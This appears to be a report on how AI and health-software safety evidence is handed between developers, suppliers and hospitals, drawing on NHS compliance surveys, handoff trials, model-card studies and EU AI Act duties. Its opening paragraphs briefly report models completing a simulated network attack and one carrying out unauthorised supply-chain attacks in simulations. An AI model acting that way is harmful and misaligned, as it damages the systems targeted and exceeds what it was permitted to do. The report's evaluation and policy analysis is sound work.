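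A model's success in a test is harder to carry over to another setting. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the institute cautioned that the result did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could get from the product. It tested OpenAI's safeguards separately. A deployer needs both results and confirmation that its own version includes the safeguards the institute tested. For a company running an open-weight model without filters, a test with safeguards off may be more relevant.

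Tests under the same conditions can also reveal changes between versions. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. This finding is a good reason not to reuse an older model's results after an upgrade, although it does not give a customer a rate of such attacks for its own system.

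### When to test again

Huang would treat any change to the model, instructions or tools as a new deployment, while Srivastava would cancel only the evidence that depends on the changed part. The fine-tuning experiments show that such dependencies are easy to overlook, since few people would have expected training on mathematics exercises to affect a model's refusals. A reasonable compromise is to treat changes with unpredictable effects as new deployments and to cancel only the dependent evidence after other changes.

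| Change | Old results to set aside | Smallest useful re-test |
|---|---|---|
| New hospital or new kind of patient | Alert thresholds, error rates and number of alerts | A silent run on local patients |
| Fine-tuning or a new model | All safety results | The full set of safety tests, run several times |
| Compression or a new host | Exact scores | The same cases on both versions, with a count of changed answers |
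| New instructions or tools | Results for any behaviour they could affect | Tests of those behaviours and a general safety check |
| New screen or alert setting | Results for staff and system working together | A supervised trial with staff |

A re-test of 16,000 records found that the electrocardiogram algorithm kept its accuracy through a change of software, definition and location. This result does not justify less testing, because the developers could not have known it in advance.

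A partial re-test works best as a comparison. Suppose the triage firm runs 400 old patient notes through the March version twice, and 20 get a different urgency level the second time. It then runs the same 400 notes through the successor. If 24 levels differ from the first run, the change is within the usual variation. If 80 differ, the assistant behaves differently, and a clinician should look at which patients it now rates lower. This takes far fewer cases than proving a low error rate, but it can miss a rare and dangerous error.

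The order of the tests can save money too. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks for hosts. The first confirms that the settings are correct, and a host must pass it before going on. Another takes five minutes and catches basic faults in image handling, while a slower one uses long answers to expose problems that short tests miss. The sequence takes about 15 hours on two large servers. The AI Security Institute has released a tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

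These rules all depend on somebody telling the hospital about the change. To catch unannounced changes, the hospital could run the same few hundred notes through the system every week and investigate if more answers than usual change.

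## Records and surveys: what organisations do with the evidence they receive

A hospital can retest its software after a change only if it knows what software it has and what the supplier found. England's National Health Service (NHS) has had national standards for passing on this information since 2009. In 2025, researchers asked NHS organisations how many of their digital systems had the safety documents produced under these standards. The organisations reported having none for about 70% of the systems.

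### Two standards and the handoff between them

The standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer keeps a hazard log of the ways the product could harm a patient and what it has done about each. It also writes a clinical safety case report, which summarises the argument and evidence that the product is safe. A clinical safety officer, a clinician with some training in digital safety, oversees the work. A hospital that deploys the system then does the same for its own wards under DCB0160. Each customer therefore has to write its own report, even if the manufacturer sends the same one to all of them.

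Shahidipour (2026), a regulatory specialist at NHS England, explains in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* that the manufacturer must send the hospital its safety case report and point out any "transferred" risk controls, which are precautions that only the hospital can take. These controls are conditions of use. In the triage example, the software firm would list the rule that nurses enter a level before they see the suggestion. The hospital would have to confirm that its nurses work this way. It would also have to reassess the risk before introducing the night screen, because DCB0160 covers updates too.

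The standards do not cover everyone in the chain. The company that trained the general-purpose language model does not make a health IT system, so it presumably owes the hospital nothing under DCB0129. Shahidipour adds that the standards exclude medical software that is not part of a health IT system. The manufacturer of such software follows ISO 14971, an international standard for medical devices, and can keep its risk files private as long as it tells users about the remaining risks. If the triage firm removed the link to patients' records and sold the assistant as a separate device, the hospital could lose its right to see the safety case.

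### What 204 NHS organisations reported

Nobody monitors compliance with the two standards centrally. To measure compliance, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in February and March 2025. Most were trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and the rest were regional planning bodies called integrated care boards. By June, 204 had answered, and 178 of those gave usable data on 14,747 deployments. A product in use at ten trusts counts as ten deployments, since each trust needs its own assessment.

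Oskrochi and colleagues called a deployment fully assured if the organisation reported both safety case reports. The median organisation had fully assured 25.6% of its deployments. Pooling all the deployments gives these figures:

| Safety case reports held | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,612 of 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only (DCB0129) | 746 of 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Deploying organisation's only (DCB0160) | 415 of 9,014 | 4.6% |
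| Neither | 5,982 of 8,536 | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations answered only some of the questions.

The pooled 17.3% is lower than the median because organisations with many systems tended to have assured a smaller share of them. For example, if one trust has assured 5 of its 10 systems and another 19 of its 190, their average rate is 30%, but together they have assured only 12% of their systems.

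In most cases both the manufacturer's report and the organisation's own assessment were missing, so the problem usually arose before there was any evidence to mishandle. When an organisation had the manufacturer's report, it lacked its own assessment about a third of the time. About a fifth of the organisations' own assessments had no accompanying manufacturer's report. A hospital in that position has examined its wards without the list of precautions the manufacturer expected it to take.

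The widely quoted figure of more than 10,000 unassured deployments is an extrapolation. Oskrochi and colleagues counted 5,982 among the 143 organisations that answered every question, and assumed that the other organisations were similar. At least 41% of the 14,747 deployments have no documents, even if every deployment at the other organisations was fully assured, and the share could be as high as 83% if none of them were.

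### Why the documents were missing

About three-quarters of deployments in the study had no manufacturer's report on file. This suggests that many NHS buyers did not check compliance with DCB0129, or kept no record of doing so, although Shahidipour writes that they check routinely. One organisation said it did not request the report when buying software, because suppliers should provide it by default. Another had asked, but some suppliers misunderstood the standard and had nothing to send. A third had started its safety process only in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades.

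These comments are the study's best evidence about how public bodies buy software, but they are a selection of written remarks, so they do not show how common each explanation is. They also describe suppliers that had no document more clearly than suppliers that refused to share one. A hospital with no document on file may not know whether its supplier lacked one or withheld it.

Some buyers get help from a national supplier scheme. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to submit a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log that are good enough for a deploying organisation to base its own assessment on. Outside such schemes, buyers' requirements can differ. Pavard (2026), in *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance*, complains that organisations want different formats and levels of detail, so manufacturers keep rewriting the same material.

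A supplier can also draft the hospital's own safety case report. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* has a space for the customer's name and wording to the effect that the hospital has reviewed the supplier's documents and keeps a local hazard log. This could save a safety officer hours of typing and leave more time for the wards. But a busy officer could also fill in the name and skip the review, and anyone counting documents would still record the hospital as compliant.

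Many safety officers have little time for each deployment. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* summarises a further analysis that the same research team published in August 2026. NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average, and written comments suggested that even this figure was too high, because most officers had other duties. The average trust in the original study had 107 deployments, or about 82 for each full-time officer. With 220 working days, an officer could spend less than three days a year on each, including time to review updates.

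### Does a missing document mean a dangerous system?

Oskrochi and colleagues counted documents, but at one point they describe the 70.1% as systems for which nobody had carried out a risk assessment, which goes further than their data. Pavard points out that a manufacturer may have a good report that the hospital never requested or did not keep. For the manufacturer this is a filing problem, and the product is no more dangerous, but the hospital cannot follow precautions it has not read.

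The percentages also depend on what each organisation counted as a health IT system. Some trusts reported three systems and others more than a thousand. One included only its five core patient-record systems. If that trust had assured all five, it would score 100%, but if it then counted 95 smaller tools with no documents, its score would fall to 5%. Oskrochi and colleagues think that narrow definitions hide many unassured systems and that the true gap is probably wider. Pavard sees organisations make the opposite mistake, applying the standards to every digital tool regardless of risk. Organisations can cite an official text for either a broad or a narrow definition, because the original standard covers almost any product that provides information for care, while later guidance limits it to products that influence a patient's care in real time or nearly so.

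Old systems are the most contested part of the count. In October 2024, a council of NHS clinical safety officers argued that systems that had run for years without trouble probably carried less risk. Pavard agrees that staff know how to manage these systems' problems, and doubts that writing a safety case years later would make anyone safer. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that a fault can stay hidden for years. For example, errors in software that calculates patients' risk of heart disease went unnoticed or uncorrected from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. Oskrochi and colleagues also doubt that any system has gone without an update since 2012, and an update should trigger a review.

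The reply is good but incomplete. Ariane 4's guidance software had also worked for years before it failed in Ariane 5. But the study does not show whether the faulty systems in its examples lacked safety cases, or whether a safety case would have exposed the faults. It also does not compare harm from assured and unassured systems. Such a comparison would be difficult because a hospital that takes safety seriously may report more incidents as well as keep better documents, so its assured systems could look more dangerous than another hospital's unassured ones.

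Having the documents does not prove safety either. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the documents' quality, and they know of safety cases that were barely adapted from a template, copied from another organisation or left unchanged after an update. The 17.3% may therefore overstate the share of deployments that were properly examined.

Both sides have a commercial interest in clinical safety work. Oskrochi provides paid safety-officer services, and Pavard's firm sells help with both standards. Ben Jeeves, chair of the safety officers' council, accepted the findings even though the council takes a more relaxed view of old systems. He called the findings "alarming but not surprising" in Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*.

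### Changes to the NHS rules in 2026

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026) asked manufacturers and health organisations for their views between 29 June and 11 September. NHS England had already held 11 focus groups, all of which wanted the standards to stay mandatory. Participants consistently found the enforcement mechanisms too weak. They also identified gaps in how the standards deal with AI and interacting systems.

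It is unclear how binding the standards are at present. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is "legally required". But in the supporting information for the consultation, NHS England writes that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which means they must take them into account, a weaker duty than having to follow them. Parliament has since allowed for standards that health bodies must obey, from July 2025, and for that duty to cover IT suppliers, from February 2026. NHS England expects to use these powers for future versions, so the organisations in the 2025 study were not yet under the stricter duty.

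Meanwhile, one check on suppliers has become less demanding. NHS buyers use a form called the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which includes DCB0129. HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026) reports that the version introduced in April has fewer questions and no longer requires the supplier's safety officer to take NHS Digital's training. A shorter form might persuade more buyers to use it. The change to training is harder to reconcile with the study by Oskrochi and colleagues, who already considered the usual 9 to 12 hours of training too little.

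The government has also accepted all 44 recommendations from a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*. It is introducing monitoring of AI medical devices throughout their use, which could reveal failures that a safety case written before deployment would miss.

### Local testing in US hospitals

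Unlike the NHS study, American surveys cover whether hospitals test the software themselves. The American Hospital Association sends its members and other hospitals an annual questionnaire about information technology, which since 2023 has included questions about predictive models, such as the sepsis model that performed poorly in Michigan.

In 2023, 65% of hospitals used predictive models connected to their patient records. MedTech Dive reported that 61% of these hospitals had evaluated the models for accuracy on their own data. Only 44% had evaluated them for bias, meaning worse results for some groups of patients, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. In 2024, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025), 82% of hospitals using predictive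 AI evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% monitored it after introducing it. Some of the increase in evaluation may come from differences in how the two analyses counted an evaluation.

A hospital can be among the 82% without having tested most of its models. The US government's health technology office found that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models (ASTP, 2025). Of the 147 NHS organisations with compliance data, 131 (89%) had fully assured at least one system, but only 17.3% of deployments were fully assured. Because the result depends so much on whether organisations or deployments are counted, the English and American headline figures cannot be used to judge which country's hospitals are more careful.

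The survey also has no independent check on the answers. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that the association asked the best-informed person at each hospital to reply in 2024. This is usually the chief information officer, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, and that officer may have chosen the software. NHS organisations also reported on themselves, but they were counting documents that somebody else could ask to see. An American hospital could answer yes after a careful silent run or after a quick look at the supplier's charts.

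In the 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI reported testing it for accuracy, but only 51.5% of American hospitals replied. If the others used predictive AI equally often, the true figure could range from about 42%, if none of them tested it, to 91%, if all of them did. Researchers give more weight to the kinds of hospital that reply less often, such as small ones, which makes either extreme unlikely. However, they cannot correct for hospitals that chose not to reply because they had no testing to report.

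A positive answer also doesn't show what the test found or what the hospital did about it. A hospital that found its sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases and kept using it would still count as having evaluated the model. Responsibility for acting on the results may also be unclear. Three-quarters of hospitals told ASTP that several bodies were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. This could mean that doctors, data scientists and managers all examine each model, or that each group leaves the work to the others.

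The figures on testing are already a poor guide to the software hospitals use. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. About a third used it to summarise patients' charts for handovers between nurses. Such a summary is harder to test than a sepsis score, because the hospital cannot simply compare it with what later happened to the patient.

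About half of the hospitals using AI reported developing tools themselves. Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means adapting commercial models, for example by writing instructions for them. A hospital that does this becomes an integrator, and nobody else will document its version.

### Interviews with the people who write the documents

Surveys and records rarely explain why a document is thin or absent. In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers who had documented generative AI models on open-source platforms such as Hugging Face. Earlier interview studies, mostly of companies building single-task models, had found that people generally knew what good documentation should contain but lacked time, clear guidelines or support from managers.

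The developers of generative models had more basic doubts. Some questioned whether the usual expectations of responsible AI applied to a model they were sharing openly. They struggled to decide which of a model's characteristics were feasible to measure, and the available benchmarks often failed to capture what the model could do or what risks it posed. These doubts may help to explain the vague warnings auditors found in so many model cards, since a developer who does not know how to test a model for medical use can still write that it may make medical errors.

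Tang and colleagues also found no clear norms for which company in the supply chain should document bias, risks in a particular setting or intended uses. In the triage example, the developer might leave bias to the software firm, because the firm knows that the patients will be adults in an emergency department. The firm might assume that the developer had covered it, since the developer has the training data, and the section would then be left blank.

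The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If developers know what to write but have no time, their managers can give them time or make documentation a condition of release. If nobody knows how to measure the risk, a deadline will produce more vague warnings. Tang and colleagues recommend better tools for evaluating and documenting models, recognition for people who document them well, and agreement between companies about who covers what.

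Seventeen interviews can identify these problems but cannot show how common they are. People who publish models for unknown users may face more uncertainty than a supplier with a contract. The NHS study also suggests that deciding who writes each document would not be enough, because DCB0129 and DCB0160 assign one report to the manufacturer and another to the hospital, yet most deployments had neither.

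## Experiments with people who give and receive safety information

Even if every hospital had both of its safety documents, its staff would still have to read and act on them. A good way to test whether clearer information changes what people do is to give it to only some of them and compare the results. Medical researchers have done this with another kind of handoff, between doctors at the end of a shift.

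### I-PASS and hospital shift changes

When a hospital doctor goes home, a colleague takes over patients they may never have met. I-PASS is a method for making sure the colleague learns what matters about each patient, in conversation and in writing. It is named for its five parts, shown here beside invented equivalents for the triage assistant.

| Part | Between two doctors | Between the software firm and the hospital |
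|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | How much harm a wrong suggestion could do |
| Patient summary | The patient's history and condition | The configuration the firm tested |
| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | What the hospital must check before using the assistant |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do if it does | "If you change the order of the screens, test again with nurses" |
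| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points and asks questions | The hospital explains in its own words why nurses enter a level first |

The last part has no counterpart in a model card or a manual. A firm that sends a manual does not learn whether anybody understood it. If the hospital had to explain the rule about the nurse's entry and called it a matter of record-keeping, the firm would know that the hospital did not understand the reason for it.

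*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), the main study of the method, reports a test on 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals that train paediatricians. The trainees took a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and senior doctors then watched their handoffs and gave feedback. Researchers looked for errors and harm before and after the hospitals adopted the method.

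| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that better care could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

That is about one fewer error for every 18 admissions, and one fewer case of preventable harm for every 71. The doctors also became more likely to pass on each of the 14 pieces of required information that the researchers checked. Spoken handoffs took only slightly longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4 before.

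The study's main weakness is that nobody assigned hospitals or doctors to I-PASS at random. All nine hospitals adopted it, so anything else that made them safer over the same period would also have lowered the figures. The third row of the table offers a partial check. If the later patients had been healthier, or the researchers less thorough, unpreventable harm would probably have fallen too, but it hardly changed. However, better supervision of trainees over the same period could have reduced preventable harm even without I-PASS.

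Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of the evidence on handoffs by the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that one of the other three had more errors afterwards.

### Later tests of the method

The team behind I-PASS next tried it with less money and in more kinds of hospital. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) describes its introduction at 32 hospitals, where experienced users coached the local staff. The share of spoken handoffs that covered all five parts rose from 20% to 66%, and the share of written ones rose from 10% to 74%. Trainee doctors reported 47% less harm from bad handoffs.

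This last figure is weaker evidence than the 2014 counts. In the earlier study, researchers searched for errors, but here they asked the trainees each month how many of their patients a bad handoff had harmed. The trainees knew that the method they had just learned was meant to reduce such harm. About four in ten surveys went unanswered, and the "before" figure comes from only 245 replies, most covering two to four weeks of work. At the reported rate of 1.7 serious events per doctor per year, those replies would cover roughly 16 to 32 serious events across all 32 hospitals.

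The organisers had also picked these hospitals from 80 applicants, partly for the strength of their teams, so an average hospital might do worse. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that sells I-PASS training. They designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no connection to the company analysed the data.

Two trials assigned I-PASS at random, both in intensive care, and neither found a significant effect on patients' outcomes. In one, six children's units in Argentina adopted the method in a random order, so researchers could compare units that had started with units that had not. Handoffs improved on every item, but preventable harm was 60.4 events per 1,000 days in hospital both with and without I-PASS. The margin of error runs from a 26% fall to a 34% rise, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but a 30% fall like the one in 2014 lies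 just outside that range.

The other trial covered eight intensive care units at two teaching hospitals. Clinicians felt badly prepared after 7.2% of handoffs, down from 10.2%, but patients did not leave the unit sooner or spend less time on a ventilator.

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality thinks the measures in the randomised trials may have been too crude. This criticism is fair for length of stay, because a patient whose doctor misses an instruction still goes home on the same day if a nurse corrects the mistake an hour later. It is less convincing for the Argentine trial, which counted preventable harm directly. Better handoffs may also make less difference in intensive care, because staff there watch patients closely enough to catch much of what a poor handoff leaves out.

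The agency concluded with moderate certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and harm. It raised its rating from low partly because the theory behind the method is strong and similar practices have helped in aviation. It also acknowledged that almost all the evidence of better outcomes comes from the method's developers. The agency itself had funded the 32-hospital study. *Physician inpatient handoffs* (2025), a separate review, found mixed evidence on improving doctors' handoffs and few randomised trials.

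The Argentine result is the most useful one for AI suppliers. Doctors there passed on more of the right information, but patients came to just as much harm. An audit that counts completed model cards or safety case reports measures only whether information was passed on, not whether it reduced harm.

I-PASS also worked under much easier conditions than a software firm and a hospital would face. The doctors had similar training, worked on the same ward and could question each other. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality left transfers between units out of its review, even those within one hospital, because a new team takes over and it considers that a separate problem. The software firm hands over to people in another profession and another organisation, and it has a product to sell.

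### What readers do with a model card

The closest equivalent to I-PASS in AI documentation is an experiment in which Liang and colleagues added model cards to 42 models. They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, using 92 similar models without new cards as a comparison group. Downloads rose modestly overall, but the two batches of models differed widely. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, with an uncertainty range of 11% to 48%. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for their comparison group.

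Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is doubtful, because they uploaded the two batches a week apart, in the weeks beginning 7 and 14 November 2022, and the holiday on 24 November fell within three weeks of both. Any general drop in downloads should also have appeared in the comparison group. With so few models, chance could account for much of the difference between the batches.

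A good model card can reduce downloads, so a rise in downloads would not mean better decisions either. For example, a card might warn the triage firm about frequent visitors, and the firm might sensibly choose another model.

*Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of how 30 people used model cards. The researchers began with ten specialists in ethics, language technology and related fields, only six of whom already knew about model cards. Each specialist spent an hour thinking aloud while exploring documents for a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The documents included an ordinary card and a mock-up of an interactive one, on which readers could type their own sentences, upload their own data and see how the model did on particular groups. The researchers then built a working version and showed it to analysts who use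 such models without formal training in them.

The specialists found ordinary cards full of jargon and better suited to engineers. Several wanted the card to suggest what to look at, since a newcomer does not know which questions to ask. One, who leads work on AI ethics, said, "Help me understand why this matters." Another had trouble finding the interactive features. Crisan and colleagues turned these comments into design guidelines. They did not give readers a flawed model and count how many noticed the flaw, so the study cannot show that a card leads to better choices.

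Interactivity can also overwhelm readers. In Hugging Face's *User Studies*, eight people, including two engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant, compared three formats. They found an ordinary card concise and readable, but most were overwhelmed by an interactive card from Nazneen Rajani, one of the researchers on the Crisan study. Several suggested adding it as an extra layer for advanced readers. That layer would suit the triage firm, whose engineers could type in sample notes, better than the hospital's purchasing office. A study of eight people can reveal a problem with a design, but it is too small to settle which format is best.

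The same eight people ranked the section on bias, risks and limitations second in the order in which they would read a card, and rated it among the hardest to write. Hugging Face responded with a writing tool that suggests text for this section based on the type of model, with a default for developers who do not specify a type. The company says the tool led people to create more cards. But the suggested text can describe only what is generally true of that type of model, so a hospital could not learn from it about a fault that nobody has looked for in the particular model it uses.

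In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) also propose nudging developers to document their models, along with traceability, which links the documentation to the work it describes. Traceability could matter more than the nudge to a buyer such as the triage firm, because a link to a test lets the firm check which version the developer used.

### A trial with people who buy AI systems

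None of these studies asked anyone to decide whether to deploy a system. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should choose what to disclose based on who will read it and what that person has to decide. They borrow a test from financial reporting, where information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to change the reader's decision. An experiment could apply this test by withholding the information from half of the readers and comparing the two groups' decisions.

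Suppose researchers recruit people who buy software for hospitals. Each gets a file on the triage assistant and a description of a ward. Half of the files contain a card that gives the conditions of use, the tested configuration and the unresolved doubts. The other half contain a card of the same length with more detail about how the developer trained the model. The buyers then choose whether to approve the assistant, reject it or ask for a change first, and explain why.

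The equally long card matters because having any new document may make people take more care. A German trial of a different handoff checklist, which the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes, controlled for this by giving doctors a checklist about things like insurance and vaccinations on the same tablet computer during the comparison periods. The trial found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions.

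Some of the wards should suit the assistant, and others should fail to meet one condition, for example by using the one-tap night screen. Researchers need both kinds because a card so alarming that every buyer rejected the product would get a perfect score if all the wards were unsuitable.

If 30% of buyers noticed the night screen with the ordinary card and 50% with the better one, the trial would need about 93 buyers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is far more than the eight or 30 people in the studies of card design, but recruiting that many is possible, since 204 NHS organisations answered the request for safety records.

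Buyers in an experiment don't face sales pressure or budget deadlines. A more realistic trial could follow the Argentine design and give real hospitals the new card in a random order. Months later, inspectors would visit the wards to see whether nurses still entered a level before seeing the suggestion.

### A trial with nurses

The nurse needs different information than the buyer does and has a minute or two to use it. Crisan and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to anchor on a computer's answer and trust it more than they should. They want documentation to encourage "productive skepticism", which helps readers judge when to trust a model in their own setting. A warning on the nurse's screen might encourage that skepticism, or it might make the nurse doubt every answer the model gives.

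To tell these effects apart, researchers have to count what happens to the assistant's correct suggestions as well as its wrong ones. Suppose 1,000 patients are triaged with the night screen, and the assistant rates 50 of them too low and the rest correctly. The nurse can accept a suggestion or raise it. These results are invented:

| | No warning | "The assistant may make errors" | "The assistant underrates frequent visitors" |
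|---|---|---|---|
| Low suggestions that nurses correct, out of 50 | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| Correct suggestions that nurses raise needlessly, out of 950 | 10 | 38 | 12 |
| Patients left at the wrong level | 40 | 58 | 27 |

The general warning reduces the number of seriously ill patients left in the waiting room from 30 to 20, but it also leads nurses to move 38 people up the queue unnecessarily, so everyone behind them waits longer. Researchers who counted only the first row would miss those longer waits and call the warning a success. A hospital might accept them, since missing an emergency is usually worse than moving someone up unnecessarily, but it should know about them. The specific warning does better on both measures in this example because nurses who receive it know where to look.

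The same trial could test other kinds of information. From a stated error rate of 5%, the nurse can learn how often the assistant is wrong but not for which patients. An explanation, such as "rated low because the pulse is normal", might help the nurse spot a mistake, or it might make a wrong suggestion more persuasive. Researchers would have to compare each of these with no information at all. A study that compares nurses who have an AI tool with nurses who do not, like the one Xi summarised, tests the effect of the tool, not the effect of the information given with it.

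The errors in such a trial should also be rare. Boeing's test pilots faced only one problem, and Uber's safety driver had covered the same route dozens of times before the crash. If half of the suggestions in an experiment are wrong, nurses will soon learn to check all of them, which they would not do on a ward where 19 in 20 are right.

A realistic error rate makes the trial larger. If 5% of cases contain an error, a nurse who works through 40 cases encounters only two errors. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of errors that nurses catch would take about 97 errors, and so at least 49 nurses, in each group. The true number of nurses would be higher, because a nurse who misses one error is more likely to miss the other.

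Researchers should also repeat the test some months later. In the 32-hospital study of I-PASS, the share of spoken handoffs with all five parts rose from 52% in the first six months to 66% in the next six. But the coaches were still holding monthly calls with each hospital, while the triage nurse got only half an hour of training, so the I-PASS result may not apply to the nurse.

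## What the law requires each party to hand over

Lawmakers have decided what AI suppliers must tell their customers without waiting for trials like these. The European Union has written detailed duties for most of the supply chain but has postponed many of them until December 2027 or August 2028. In the United States, a federal rule requiring suppliers to describe predictive health software ends in the last days of December 2026, and Colorado's new duties for developers are due to start on 1 January 2027.

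### From the model's developer to the integrator

The EU AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" systems, whose failure could seriously affect people's safety or rights. The rules for models came first, starting on 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 53*). The European Commission's AI Office can enforce them from a year later for new models, but only from August 2027 for models that were already on sale (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

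*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires a developer to prepare two files. One describes how the developer trained and tested the model, including the results, and goes to the authorities on request. The other, for companies that want to build the model into their own systems, must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own legal duties.

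The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the integrators' file, including the model's intended tasks, use policy, size, licence and input formats, the tools needed to integrate it, and information about the training and test data. Test results, known failures and conditions of use are not on the list. The triage firm would learn the model's approximate size, but the annex would not entitle it to any scores on medical questions. The general duty to explain limitations might entitle it to those scores, though the article does not specify how much a developer must reveal.

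Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). The code's *Model Documentation Form* marks who should receive each item:

| Information | Authorities | Integrators |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the model versions covered | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes |
| Required hardware and software | No | Yes |
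| Design choices and the assumptions behind them | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect bias in the training data | Yes | No |
| Results of safety tests | No field | No field |

A supplier of car components must give the buyer its assumptions. The assumptions on this form are more about the model's design than its use, but the integrator would not see any condition of use that a developer recorded there.

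The authority that supervises the triage firm would also have to get the developer's documents indirectly, by asking the AI Office to request them. It can obtain only the items it strictly needs.

Developers who sign the code promise to answer integrators' further questions if the answers are necessary to understand the model or comply with the Act. They have 14 days to reply, except in exceptional circumstances. The triage firm could ask what the developer knows about errors on emergency notes. If the developer had never tested the model on such notes, this chapter of the code would not require it to start. Signatories must also keep the documentation up to date, and keep old versions until ten years after the model goes on the market. An investigator could still read about the March version after the developer had retired it.

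Developers of open-source models owe neither file if they publish the weights and meet certain other conditions. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for those that could cause harm on a very large scale. A triage firm that uses a smaller open-weight model might therefore have no legal right to documentation beyond what the developer chose to put on the model card.

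A company that fine-tunes a model can become responsible for it in its own right. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that Commission guidance from July 2025 applies this only to some modifications. Under the code, such a company has to document only its modification. This keeps the paperwork proportionate, but the fine-tuning experiments showed that even a small modification can make the original safety results unreliable.

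### When a customer becomes the provider

Under the Act, the provider is the company legally responsible for a high-risk system. In the triage example, the provider is the software firm, which built the assistant and sells it under its own name.

A company can also become a provider without building anything. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, it becomes one if it puts its name on somebody else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that began using an office chatbot to decide which emergency patients to see first would probably become a provider because it had changed the chatbot's purpose.

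In July 2026, a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus specified that the original supplier must then give the new provider technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing. This is the Act's clearest duty to disclose problems along the supply chain. But a supplier can avoid this duty with one sentence clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. It then does not have to cooperate or hand over the documentation.

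The triage firm is in a different position because it licensed a model and built its own system. The firm and the developer must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the firm needs to comply fully with the Act. This gives the firm a good argument for demanding a list of known failures. But the Act does not require the agreement to include one, so a small firm may have to negotiate for it with a much larger company. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, which would help, but nobody has to use them.

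The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also makes failing to cooperate with a new provider, or failing to make a written agreement, punishable by a fine.

### What the deployer receives and must report

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires much more for deployers than Annex XII does for integrators. The software firm's instructions would have to cover:

- the assistant's purpose, and the level of accuracy that the firm tested and the hospital can expect
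- known and foreseeable circumstances that could change its accuracy or create a risk to health
- its performance for particular groups of people, "when appropriate"
- the measures for human oversight
- maintenance, software updates and any changes the firm planned in advance

The rule that nurses enter a level before they see the suggestion should appear under human oversight. It is less clear whether the firm must include its log entry about frequent visitors, because low suggestions cause no harm while nurses work in the intended order. But Article 13 also covers risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the firm could easily foresee that a busy department would want a faster screen, so it would struggle to justify leaving the entry out.

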